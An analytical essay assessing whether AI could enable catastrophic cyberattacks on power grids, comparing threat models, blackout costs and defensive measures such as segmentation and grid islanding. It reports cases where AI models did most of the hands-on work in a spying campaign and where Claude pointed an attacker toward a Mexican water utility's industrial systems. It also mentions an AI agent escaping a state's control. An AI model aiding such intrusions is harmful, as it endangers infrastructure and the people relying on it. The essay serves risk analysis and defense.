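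In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. By late September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

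A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in attacks overall, since some criminals who used to work by hand may have switched to AI. The NCSC also noted that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their AI agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. It attributed the rise in speed, scale and persistence largely to free attack software combined with cheap models. This supports the view that AI allows more and faster attempts, but it is weak evidence on whether AI gives attackers industrial expertise.

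American agencies report something similar. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) describes largely automated campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. (An executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) These campaigns ran from reconnaissance through to stealing data, and the FBI does not mention any machinery being stopped. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations. The FBI did not name victims or culprits, so it's impossible to say how many of the victims were energy companies.

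AI developers can sometimes see misuse that victims miss, because the attackers are their customers. Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a spying campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 targets. With people doing only the remaining 10% to 20%, the same team could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets, though the gain would be smaller if several targets needed human decisions at once. This is the clearest published case of AI widening an attacker's reach, but the aim was to steal information, which is simpler than shutting down a plant protected by several layers of equipment.

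### Is industrial knowledge still scarce?

Most attempts to attack industrial systems fail or do little damage, and Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that this is mainly because attackers don't understand the machinery. The article draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached any machinery.

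Two of the cases show the difference an attacker's knowledge makes. An intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. The developers of a sabotage program aimed at Israeli water plants got it to spread, but a coding error made it delete itself, and they had never finished the part meant to affect the water.

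An attacker used AI against the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, during a campaign that broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude and GPT-4.1 did much of the technical work. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a connection between the utility's network and its industrial systems as a valuable target. The attempt to get through failed because the utility's passwords were sound. Dragos, an industrial security company that examined the case, found no evidence that the attacker ever saw the industrial systems.

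The Monterrey case tested only the ability to recognise that a system is important, which is much easier than knowing how to damage it. Help Net Security therefore goes a little too far in treating the model's advice as a sign that attackers are starting to get the capability they lacked. But the failure is poor evidence about what an attacker could do now, because the models were much weaker than those on sale by December 2026.

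The specialists Sabin interviewed in August think AI is cutting the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment, while the way hackers break in stays much the same. Mueller said attackers used to have to buy a controller or work through its manuals before they could target it. A model that has processed the manuals saves them that work, but it can't supply what the manuals leave out, such as how a particular plant is wired or which alarms its staff ignore.

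### How long do defenders have?

Officials who expect rapid change say the time to prepare is short. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. After the Zero Energy results, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that the pace of progress changes the risks for every organisation.

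AISI's measurements give the warnings some support. In February it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. The next two models it tested beat both trends. The tasks are self-contained exercises, so the trend doesn't directly predict when an attack on a grid might happen.

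Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, puts more weight on existing attackers. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he reports that intruders are working inside industrial networks that the owners don't monitor. One group spent months mapping control systems across American infrastructure. Lee thinks the group behind Ukraine's 2015 and 2016 blackouts has a decade of practice. These attackers gained most of their knowledge before AI could help much. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Lee advises that "you cannot protect yourself against the unknowns if you cannot handle the knowns."

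Lee is also more worried than most about the AI that companies install themselves. If a grid company lets an AI system make operating decisions and can't reconstruct what it did, engineers may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. That would help even attackers who used no AI.

Dragos sells the monitoring that Lee recommends, and the NCSC has an interest in persuading organisations to spend more on security. Horne said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and use old weaknesses at great scale. So despite their different emphases, both sides would have a utility fix the weaknesses it already knows about.

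The two views differ on how long a utility can safely take over its defensive work. If skilled state groups remain the main threat, a company that interests them little might reasonably spread that work over several years. If AI is about to give many more people the same abilities, the state groups' lack of interest won't protect it. The NCSC thinks this is already happening to ordinary businesses. For grids it is still a forecast, and probably a sound one for the office networks of small companies, which resemble the simulated networks that models can now break into. The forecast is weaker for physical disruption.

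Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Industrial plants are an extreme case, because operators' tests and upgrades can interrupt the service they are trying to protect, while attackers don't have to avoid interruptions. Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt sensitive equipment, so a large increase in clumsy attempts could do some damage even if attackers don't become more skilled.

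### What AI doesn't speed up

Better software doesn't speed up every part of an attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 26 weeks, 20 for computer work and 6 for observing how a plant behaves in normal use. If AI did the computer work ten times faster, the intrusion would still take 8 weeks, because the observation would take just as long. An attacker also can't practice freely on a running power station, as a model can in a simulation, because a failed attempt may alert the staff.

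Attacks that destroy heavy equipment are even slower to scale up. Whoever set fire to the Berlin cable bridge had to go there, and Russia needed missiles and drones to wreck Ukrainian power stations. AI can help to choose a time or write a message, but it can't physically set a fire. A cyberattack can sometimes damage machinery, as one did at the Israeli food producer, but that attack required knowledge of the particular process.

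AI also does not change how fast a blackout's consequences arrive. Batteries, water towers and generator tanks would last as long as in any other blackout, and crews could still restore an undamaged grid by hand.

AI could make outages longer by helping attackers hit more substations, which would stretch repair crews. In Ukraine in 2015, crews needed up to six hours to restore power. If an attacker hit four times as many substations and the number of crews stayed the same, the last customers might wait a full day, long enough to drain the batteries at most phone masts and empty many water towers. Utilities normally lend each other staff after a storm, but a company that is also under attack will want to keep its own.

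Speed could also matter during a restart, when an attacker may try to find new ways back in as quickly as defenders close the old ones. AI speeds up this kind of computer work. Defenders could also use AI to hunt for the intruder, but AISI's published ranges had no active defenders, so they don't measure which side would be faster.

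## Which threat models of an AI-enabled grid attack hold up?

Attacks that cut power to up to a few million people for hours or a few days fit the record best. Researchers have also described attacks that black out about 100 million Americans for a week or more. Such an attack is physically possible, but it would cause several thousand times as much disruption as the largest blackout hackers have caused, and the states most able to attempt it have strong reasons not to. The claim that a year without power could kill up to 90% of Americans originated in a novel.

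### The main scenarios

A threat model describes who attacks, with what capacity, on what scale and with what harm. The most detailed public one for a power grid, *Business Blackout* (2015), predates today's AI. Lloyd's, the insurance market, wrote it with the University of Cambridge. In its scenario, a group that investigators never identify hires hackers who damage 50 generators and leave 93 million people in 15 American states and Washington DC without power. In the mildest version, about half the area has power again within three days and some places wait up to two weeks. In the harshest, the hackers damage 100 generators and utilities need four weeks to reconnect 90% of the region. Lloyd's estimated the loss at between $243 billion and $1,024 billion.

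The scenario was a test for insurers. Lloyd's calls it improbable but places it within the one-in-200-year range of events that insurers must be able to withstand. If the yearly chance were exactly one in 200, there would be a 95% chance of no such attack in the eleven years since 2015, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about whether that estimate is right.

GovAI, a London research centre on AI policy, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a $100 billion loss would require a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. The attackers could be a leading state or a less skilled group with very capable AI. GovAI's researchers worked on this threat model in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so much of the analysis probably predates the jump in AI hacking results during 2026.

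*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, looks at smaller attacks. Two of its nine risk models cover sabotage of infrastructure, and the larger of the two involves about a million customers. The paper puts the attackers at level four on a five-level scale, where level one is an amateur and level five is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

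### Comparing them in person-days

GovAI's scenario leaves 100 million people without power for seven days, or 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or about 56,000 customer-days. Dividing the person-days by the customer-days gives about 12,000, in line with GovAI's statement that its scenario is four orders of magnitude worse than any grid cyberattack on record. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, the Ukrainian total is 140,000 person-days and the ratio falls to 5,000.

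| Blackout | Person-days without power | Multiple of Ukraine 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 140,000 | 1 |
| Larger model by Murray and colleagues, for each day it lasts | 2.5 million | 18 |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 25 million | 180 |
| Puerto Rico, September to December 2017 | 270 million | 1,900 |
| Lloyd's, mildest version | 350 million | 2,500 |
| GovAI | 700 million | 5,000 |
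| Lloyd's, harshest version | 1.3 billion | 9,000 |
| Whole United States for a year | 124 billion | 900,000 |

The Iberian figure is based on the assumption that 60 million people were without power for ten hours on average. The Lloyd's figures are 93 million people multiplied by the average time without power, 3.8 days in the mildest version and 13.8 days in the harshest.

Puerto Rico's blackout caused hundreds of millions of person-days without power because about 3 million people waited months while crews rebuilt a wrecked network. Iberia lost a whole grid at once, but GovAI's scenario is 28 times bigger than that blackout. It affects more people and lasts longer, and outages have so far lasted that long only when there was physical damage or a shortage of working power stations.

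### What does a person-day cost?

GovAI's estimate of $100 billion for 700 million person-days works out to about $143 per person per day. Lloyd's mildest scenario, which has half as many person-days, gives a fairly close figure if only the sales that businesses lose directly are counted. Those come to $60.9 billion, or about $173 per person-day in 2015 prices and about $235 today. Lloyd's larger figure of $243 billion is the output that the American economy would lose over five years.

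How big an attack must be to cause $100 billion in damage depends on how the damage is measured. At $143 per person per day, it takes 700 million person-days of blackout. At the roughly $690 implied by the five-year figure, it takes 145 million, or about 20 million people without power for a week. People who disagree about whether a $100 billion grid attack is nearly impossible or within reach may therefore agree about the attackers and be measuring the damage differently.

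Past blackouts provide a rough check on these rates. The joint US-Canadian inquiry into the August 2003 blackout reported American losses of $4 billion to $10 billion. If 40 million Americans were without power for an average of 20 hours, that is $120 to $300 per person-day, or about $210 to $525 in today's prices. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion, which is closer to $100 per person-day, in a country with well under half of American output per person. So GovAI's rate looks low for the United States, perhaps by a factor of two or three. But the daily cost of a week-long blackout may differ from that of a day-long one. Firms can make up some lost work later, but those that stay shut for a week also lose stock and customers.

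If the 2003 rates are right, a $100 billion blackout would require about 190 million to 480 million person-days without power, or 100 million people losing power for two to five days. That would be easier to cause than a week-long blackout, but it is still more than a thousand times larger than the outage hackers caused in Ukraine.

A threat model that counts only economic damage leaves out a large part of the harm, because blackouts also kill people. At the 8 to 13 deaths per million person-days seen in past blackouts, GovAI's scenario of a week-long blackout would kill about 5,600 to 9,100 people. In a study of bioterrorism, which GovAI summarises in its annual report, Luca Righetti treated 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, the blackout deaths would add $47 billion to $76 billion to the economic damage.

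Hurricanes are a worse yardstick for a cyberattack. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a rogue-AI scenario in which hospitals, ports and infrastructure slow to a crawl. It bases the estimate on what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had hit the whole United States. Maria did an estimated $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, about 87% of the island's yearly output. But much of that was wrecked homes, roads and power lines, and a cyberattack wouldn't cause that kind of physical destruction.

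### Would the power stay off that long?

When a grid collapses with its equipment intact, operators have usually restored most customers within a day or two and the rest within about four days. Both large scenarios need something to slow restoration. GovAI considered two ways an attacker could do this, by physically damaging critical equipment or by triggering a cascading outage and then sustaining it. With an average outage of a week, the last customers would wait two weeks if operators reconnected people at a steady rate.

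Lloyd's attributes part of the delay in restoring power to utilities whose generators are undamaged. They hesitate to reconnect them because nobody yet knows what destroyed the others, and they fear permanent damage more than lost revenue. An attack could cause this hesitation where a storm could not, because engineers trust their machines again once the storm has passed.

But the losses in the scenario make it hard to believe that officials would accept the utilities' caution for two weeks while parts of New York City stayed dark. In the mildest version, electricity companies lose $1.15 billion in sales while businesses lose $60.9 billion. Utilities that weigh only their own revenue would count about 2% of the direct loss. A government would count all of it, and could order the machines back on or promise to pay for any that burn out. Some delay is plausible. Ontario rationed power for over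 a week in 2003, when many of its reactors were slow to restart.

An attacker could also target the recovery. Axios' *The Big One*, published in February 2026, collected the fears of seven former officials and security experts. One of them, former US defense secretary Leon Panetta, worries that AI will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster, cut power, and perhaps disable backup systems. Attacking the recovery is the part of GovAI's second route that nobody has demonstrated on a large grid.

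Stored water, fuel and battery power make the length of an outage matter more than its modelled cost suggests. In the Lloyd's model, direct business losses rise in proportion to the time without power, so a day in the second week costs the same as the first day. That may be reasonable for an office that closes when the lights go out, but it is wrong for water, hospitals and care homes, which mostly cope on the first day and get into trouble as tanks and fuel run out. Lloyd's does describe phone networks lasting several hours on batteries, as they did in Iberia ten years later.

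Those delays could also make one attack look like several. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with a scenario set in 2030 in which the power is cut, bank withdrawals fail, phone lines go dead, flights are grounded and hospitals run on limited backup power. Officials in the scenario suspect that the attack is too widespread and well coordinated to be the work of one adversary. But a blackout alone would cause most of these failures within hours. Officials who mistook its effects for separate attacks could greatly overestimate their enemy while deciding how to respond.

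### Where the 90% figure comes from

The claim that a year-long blackout could kill nine in ten Americans began as a claim about nuclear weapons. Congress had set up a commission on electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, which can damage electronics across a continent. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which about 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack. Bartlett asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether that was realistic.

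Graham thought the novel's figure was about right, reasoning that a country without its infrastructure might support about 30 million people as a rural economy, a tenth of the population at the time. The commission's own 2008 report on infrastructure contains no such estimate. Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the commission, later presented the figure to Congress as the commission's finding, without mentioning the novel.

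So the number rests on a novel's plot and a rough guess about how many people could live off the land. In the novel, the pulse ruins most cars and electronics along with the grid, but after a cyberattack on the grid, lorries, tractors and diesel generators would still run for as long as they had fuel.

No large country has gone a year without electricity, so the 90% claim can't be tested directly. At New York's 2003 death rate, the whole United States would lose about 1.6 million people in a year. The claim implies 306 million, about 190 times as many. Deaths would probably rise well above the New York rate if food stopped moving, and historical famines are the only evidence of how far. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about one person in eight over several years. A modern city has fewer people who can grow food, so a total collapse might be worse. But 90% would die only if, for a whole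 year, nobody restored enough power to run refineries, pumps and grain depots and no help arrived from abroad. Ukraine has kept essential services going on part of its capacity while under bombardment.

A nationwide blackout that lasted a year could plausibly kill millions. The claim that it would kill 90% of the population has no basis, and no published account of a cyberattack explains how it would keep the power off for that long.

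### Multiplying actors, attempts, success and harm

The large scenarios describe one attack. Murray and colleagues wanted to know how much damage to expect in a typical year, and how much AI adds to it. For each of their nine models they multiply four numbers:

expected yearly loss = groups attacking × attempts per group per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In an invented example, five groups each attempt two attacks a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success causes $500 million of harm, so the expected loss is $250 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. A modeller who overestimated all four numbers by half would likewise get a loss about five times too high.

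An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With ten stages at 74% each, it is about 5%. Raising each stage to 80% more than doubles it, to 11%. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter as much as a breakthrough at one.

To estimate how AI affects these numbers, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if AI could solve hacking exercises of a given difficulty. They used two sets of exercises, one from competitions and one built from real software flaws. They then drew thousands of random combinations of values from the experts' ranges. For AI at its late-2025 level, expected losses rose in seven of the nine models.

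Human experts made these estimates for only one threat model, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, including both infrastructure threat models, the estimates came from language models simulating experts. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, the language models predicted less added risk than the human experts did, and with more confidence.

This produced strange results in two of the models, where AI appeared to *reduce* the expected loss. Part of the reason is that the simulated experts sometimes replaced a lopsided range, with a small chance of enormous harm, with a narrow one. For example, an attack that usually costs $100 million but has a one-in-ten chance of costing $10 billion has an average cost of about $1.1 billion. An estimator who forgets the rare case will put it at $100 million. Blackouts carry this kind of risk, since one long outage can do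 more harm than a hundred short ones.

Murray and colleagues list this problem and others. Public data on failed attacks are scarce. The models leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers get past the safeguards on AI systems. The exercises don't test industrial equipment, which matters a great deal for a grid. The team therefore advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommends them for rough comparisons, such as which kinds of attack to worry about first.

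In the infrastructure models, better AI attracts more attackers to large facilities, but successful attacks increase more at small ones. This pattern fits what is known from other sources.

The larger infrastructure model is the closest of these scenarios to something that has happened, because its million customers are about four times the number affected in Ukraine in 2015. If the outage lasted six hours, phone masts would start to stop working, but most taps would keep running. At GovAI's rate, the outage would cost about $360 million a day and would have to last four weeks to reach $10 billion.

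### Why GovAI thinks people are the limit

GovAI found no single narrow bottleneck for a $100 billion attack, such as finding a software flaw or understanding a turbine, that AI would only have to overcome to make the attack possible. The limit seems to be operational capacity, meaning the people, money, skill and organisation to combine many different abilities in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

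Attacking many companies is hard because each one the attacker enters makes discovery more likely. Suppose each company entered has a 1% chance per month of noticing and warning the rest. An attacker hiding in three companies for six months has an 83% chance of staying hidden. With 100 companies, the chance is about 0.2%. The Lloyd's story depends on a few companies keeping quiet after they spot something odd.

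GovAI then asks what this means for AI developers, many of whom have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches some dangerous ability. A scenario is useful for setting such a threshold if the danger changes a lot at the moment a model crosses it. GovAI argues that the $100 billion attack fails this test for both of the groups it considers:

- **Less skilled attackers** would need AI so capable that it would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. Developers should have reacted to those already.
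- **Leading states** may already have the capacity, so making the attack easier for them has an unclear effect. What holds them back, outside a war, is the prospect of retaliation or escalation.

It concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it, though still useful for understanding risks to infrastructure.

Some security experts support the point about states. Paul Nakasone, who ran Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, told Axios that the United States would not necessarily respond "only in cyberspace". Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because nobody would want to use up their best tools on everything at once. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, disagreed and said an attack on an unprecedented scale was certain, perhaps within one to five years. He named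 Russia as a possible culprit because Moscow is "more desperate" than Beijing, which suggests that deterrence depends on which state is being deterred.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state already inside food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage, and the experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Such an accident would probably be local, because GovAI's scenario needs many things to go wrong together, and an agent misbehaving in one network wouldn't be enough.

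### Could AI supply the coordination?

If attacks are limited by a shortage of organised, skilled labour, AI agents look like a direct substitute for that labour. Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that cyberattacks have not had large strategic effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work around secrecy rules inside their own governments, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale.

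AI could most directly ease the shortage of experts. In the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, AI agents did most of the hands-on work against about 30 targets, which is already "dozens". Working faster would also help attackers stay hidden. In the example above, an attacker who finished the work at 100 companies in two weeks instead of six months would have about a 60% chance of going unnoticed, up from 0.2%. If AI can shorten preparation that much, a large part of GovAI's constraint goes away.

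There are reasons to expect less compression than that in a grid attack. The spying campaign only had to copy files, while a grid attack has to produce a physical effect in many different plants at about the same time, and Sulmeyer's point about predicting effects applies to each plant. Agents could rehearse in a simulation, but the simulation would be only as good as the attacker's information about the plant. AISI's published tests run a model against one simulated network at a time, so there is no public measurement of how well agents coordinate across dozens of defended organisations.

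The attacker would then have to sustain the outage while alert defenders disconnected computers and sent crews to work by hand. Cheap labour helps the attacker least at this stage, because a hacker can attack very little in a substation that crews operate manually.

So AI probably weakens the constraint GovAI describes without removing it, and weakens it more for starting a large blackout than for prolonging one. This matters most for a middling state already at war, which falls between the two groups in GovAI's argument. Such a state has less to lose from retaliation and may lack only the teams, so AI could enable it to carry out an attack it would already like to make.

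GovAI replies that AI capable of helping less skilled attackers attack the grid would be more dangerous in other areas. That is an argument about priorities, and it doesn't make the grid any safer. It also relies on safeguards against those other dangers helping to protect the grid, which they might not do. A developer can refuse most requests about pathogens with little downside, but the skills for attacking a network are largely the ones its owners need to test it.

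### The $10 billion attack

GovAI suggests that attacks causing about $10 billion of damage are qualitatively easier and would make better thresholds. At GovAI's own rate of damage per person-day, that is 70 million person-days without power, or 10 million people without power for a week. Such an attack still doesn't look easy, since it would be 500 times the size of the 2015 Ukrainian blackout.

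The 2003 blackout is better evidence for this. It cost the United States about $7 billion to $17 billion in today's prices, with no attacker and little damaged equipment, and most customers had power again within two days. An attacker aiming to cause $10 billion in losses would need to set off one collapse of that size, but would not need to interfere with the recovery. Causing $100 billion in losses would also require stopping operators from restoring power for days, and the evidence that AI would help is weakest for that step.

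No hacker has set off a cascading outage of that size either. The Ukrainian attacks disconnected local customers directly, and the rest of the grid stayed up. But grids collapsed by accident in 2003 and 2025, and the $10 billion scenario requires little more than causing a similar collapse on purpose. An AI developer looking for a warning sign would do better to test whether a model could start such a collapse than to wait for evidence that it could leave 100 million people without power for a week.

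## Where are the windows for hardening and response?

Defenders have the most time before the power fails. Attackers spent months inside Ukrainian networks before cutting off electricity, and staff can use a period like that to find intruders. Once a grid starts to collapse, only automatic equipment reacts fast enough. After the collapse, people can act again, but they have only a few hours while phones still work and a few days while tanks and generators last. By then it is too late to buy batteries, sign fuel contracts or teach a crew to run a substation by hand.

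The table shows the buffer times on a single time scale. The seven to nine days in the last row come from Stockton, who reports that some American water systems store enough diesel to last that long.

| Time after the collapse starts | What stops | What buys more time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | The grid | Correct relay settings, more plants that control voltage | Grid operators, plant owners |
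| At once | Home broadband, filling stations, most home oxygen machines | Battery units, generators, oxygen cylinders | Households, fuel companies, oxygen suppliers |
| Under an hour to several hours | Sewage pumping stations | Fixed or mobile generators, appeals to use less water | Water companies |
| 2 to 8 hours | Phone masts | Bigger batteries, roaming between networks | Phone companies, regulators |
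| 2 to 8 hours | Portable oxygen machines | Public places to recharge | Health services, councils |
| About a day | Taps in towns with a water tower | Generators at the pumps | Water companies |
| 1 to 3 days | Many sites on diesel, including some hospitals | Refuelling, lower consumption | Site owners, fuel suppliers, governments |
| 2 to 3 days | Dialysis patients' safe wait between sessions | Clinics with power and clean water | Health services |
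| 7 to 9 days | Best-stocked waterworks | Refuelling | Water companies, fuel suppliers |

The length of the blackout determines which of these measures matter. In April 2025, nearly all of Spain had power again after about 18 hours, so the outage drained most mast batteries but few generator tanks. The Berlin outage of January 2026 lasted about four and a half days, long enough to empty most generator tanks that nobody refilled.

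### The months before an attack

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each week of noticing an intruder. If the attackers need 26 weeks, the company has a 74% chance of catching them in time. If AI cuts the intrusion to 8 weeks, the chance falls to 34%. To get back to 74%, staff would have to be three times as likely to notice the intruder in any given week.

Companies can defend themselves better by monitoring their industrial networks as well as their office ones, and by learning quickly what others have found. According to CSIS, American information-sharing centres have suffered funding cuts, and some now charge membership fees, which small utilities can least afford. AI can also help defenders look for weaknesses. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits so that more than 150 companies and the US government could use its Mythos model for this. But fixing a flaw is often harder than finding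 it, because a power station may have to wait until its next planned shutdown to install a fix that an office computer could install overnight.

*Segmentation* slows an intruder down by separating the computers that run a company's machinery from its office network, with only a few guarded connections between them. An attacker using AI against the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, never reached the control systems because the passwords were sound. The main drawback is inconvenience. Engineers and suppliers lose some remote access, so somebody has to drive to the site, and installing the barriers may interrupt the plant's operations. Small remote sites need protection too. In Poland, attackers damaged equipment at wind and solar farms, so a barrier at the grid company's head office would probably not have helped.

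If an intruder gets through anyway, crews can still restore an undamaged grid by hand, provided the company has enough of them. For example, if a utility has 120 substations and a crew needs two hours to reach and switch each one, 20 crews would finish in 12 hours and ten crews in 24. A company that normally runs its substations remotely has little commercial reason to keep and train the extra ten crews. Regulators who want that capacity will probably have to require it or let the company charge customers for it.

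Testing should also cover black start. Realistic tests might have revealed that several Spanish plants could not start stably without outside power. Testing one plant takes some staff time and loses some sales. But an operator can't test the whole process without blacking out a region, so nobody does. Stockton notes that utilities in the continental United States have never had to use black start to restore power after a blackout. After the Texas freeze of 2021, the head of the state's grid operator said that recovering from a total collapse might have taken weeks.

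One partial substitute is Liberty Eclipse, an Energy Department exercise programme that lets utilities practise restoring power against an attacker in a controlled setting. Large batteries that can set the frequency of a dead grid might also speed up a restart, but Stockton expects any benefit to be years away.

Spare transformers help a grid recover from physical destruction. A large one costs millions of dollars, weighs hundreds of tonnes and may fit only some sites, so it makes sense for companies to share them. If ten companies each have a 2% chance per year of needing a spare, two shared spares would be enough in all but about one year in a thousand. This assumes that failures are independent, as equipment faults roughly are. An attacker could destroy several transformers in one night and empty the pool, so a pool sized for accidents is too small for a war, as Ukraine's need for foreign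 equipment suggests.

### The seconds of the collapse

In Iberia, 33 seconds passed between the first large trip and zero voltage, so the outcome depended on equipment that engineers had installed and set beforehand. CNMC (2026), Spain's regulator for competition, energy and telecommunications, recommends more regular inspections of protection systems and checks that plants still work properly after their initial certification. It also wants consistent Spanish and European limits on how high the voltage may rise and for how long.

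These measures are cheap compared with new construction, and they address the early-tripping relays and high voltage limit behind the Iberian collapse. Better settings would help whether a fault or an intruder caused the first trip. Settings can change after an inspection, so inspectors have to check them repeatedly.

### Splitting the grid on purpose

The Iberian collapse stopped at the French border because protection devices cut the lines there. Stockton wants the United States to prepare similar cuts in advance that would divide its three big grids into multistate islands, each able to run alone. The islands would follow the territories of existing balancing authorities, the 64 organisations that match supply and demand in their own areas. Small neighbouring authorities, such as the ten on the Florida peninsula, would combine.

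He argues that grids break into islands during a collapse anyway, usually in the wrong places. In 2003, most of the islands that formed in the north-eastern United States and Canada went dark within minutes. Two large ones survived because their generation happened to match their demand. One covered much of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces, and the other was in western New York, near the Niagara Falls power plant. Planned boundaries would make that match more likely. Islands that kept power could then supply neighbouring areas that had lost it, which is much quicker than a black start.

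Stockton also thinks islands would be cheaper than *microgrids*, small networks that can disconnect from the grid and run on their own generators. Microgrids average about $2 million to $4 million per megawatt, depending on the type. The United States has about 700 microgrids and more than 148,000 public water systems. Giving each water system a tenth of a megawatt at the lower price would cost about $31 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since many waterworks need only an ordinary diesel generator for the first few days. But Stockton is right that an island covering several states would contain the waterworks, phone masts and fuel depots that a hospital depends on, while a hospital's microgrid would not.

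The islands stop voltage and frequency disturbances from spreading, but they don't stop malicious software from moving between companies, as Stockton acknowledges. They could block most of an attack that starts from a few companies and needs a cascading outage to black out the rest. They would do little against an attacker who already has access to companies in every island, because that attacker wouldn't need the cascade.

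### When to separate

Separating too late is useless, and separating too early cuts off people who would have kept their power. Stockton considers two triggers.

If grid conditions trigger the split, relays or operators would open the lines between islands when frequency, voltage or power flows crossed a set limit. This would keep the grid connected for as long as possible, so operators could try everything else first. But a collapse can cross several states within seconds, and it is very hard to set a relay to distinguish a recoverable disturbance from the start of a collapse. A mistaken split would disturb neighbouring areas and could make things worse. An attacker might also falsify the readings.

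Florida already has an automatic scheme that separates the peninsula from the rest of the eastern grid in a severe event. This is probably easier there than it would be in the middle of the country, because Florida has few connections to the north.

The other trigger is a warning. The president would declare a *grid security emergency*, a power in the Federal Power Act that applies when an attack on the grid is under way or imminent. The energy secretary could then order companies to separate. Stockton suggests issuing the orders in stages, much as the military raises its alert level:

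1. Bring power stations and lines back from maintenance and start the slow generators, some of which need more than 12 hours.
2. Confirm which lines will open, and prepare to work without the usual control computers.
3. Gradually reduce imports in areas that are short of generation, cutting off some customers if necessary.
4. Open the last connections.

A warning from intelligence agencies doesn't depend on the grid's own sensors, but it may be wrong or come too late. An enemy might fake preparations for an attack to trick the United States into splitting its own grid. A president might hesitate to order the split because it would cause blackouts. One former regulator told Stockton that the entire grid could separate because of a social media post. He favours using warnings as the main trigger, with grid conditions as a fallback.

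Whether that is wise depends largely on how often the alarm would be false. Suppose each split leaves 10 million people without power for three days, or 30 million person-days. At the death rates seen in past blackouts, 8 to 13 per million person-days, that would kill roughly 240 to 390 people, though rotating the cuts should lower the toll. GovAI's large attack scenario comes to 700 million person-days. With five false alarms for every real attack, the six splits would cause 180 million person-days of outage, so the islands would have to prevent about a quarter of the blackout to offset that. With 20 false alarms, they would have to prevent 90%. No one knows the real ratio. The case for islands is therefore much stronger in a war that has already started than in a crisis that might pass without an attack.

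### Shortage inside an island

Some islands could never supply everyone. California, for example, imports a lot of electricity, and separation would stop those imports. Its operators would have to choose who kept power, probably hospitals, waterworks and military bases, and leave many other customers off until the emergency ended. Stockton acknowledges that some of those customers would die in very hot or cold weather. Islands that rely on gas-fired power stations would also need their pipelines to keep working.

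The transmission managers he interviewed dislike the idea because areas that share a grid can help each other. One said that splitting up would "throw these advantages out the window". The north-eastern blackout of November 1965 supports their view. Operators on Long Island disconnected from New York City to save their own system, but Long Island went dark anyway and the city lost the power it had been receiving from there. Federal investigators concluded that operators shouldn't be too quick to separate and that neighbours need to agree in advance when to do it.

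Utilities also fear lawsuits from customers who lose power, which people in the industry called a "showstopping" problem. In 2019, the Californian utility PG&E cut power to some areas to keep its lines from starting wildfires. Customers sued for $2.5 billion, but the state's supreme court rejected their claims. Stockton wants Congress to give grid companies nationwide similar protection and to pay for the planning.

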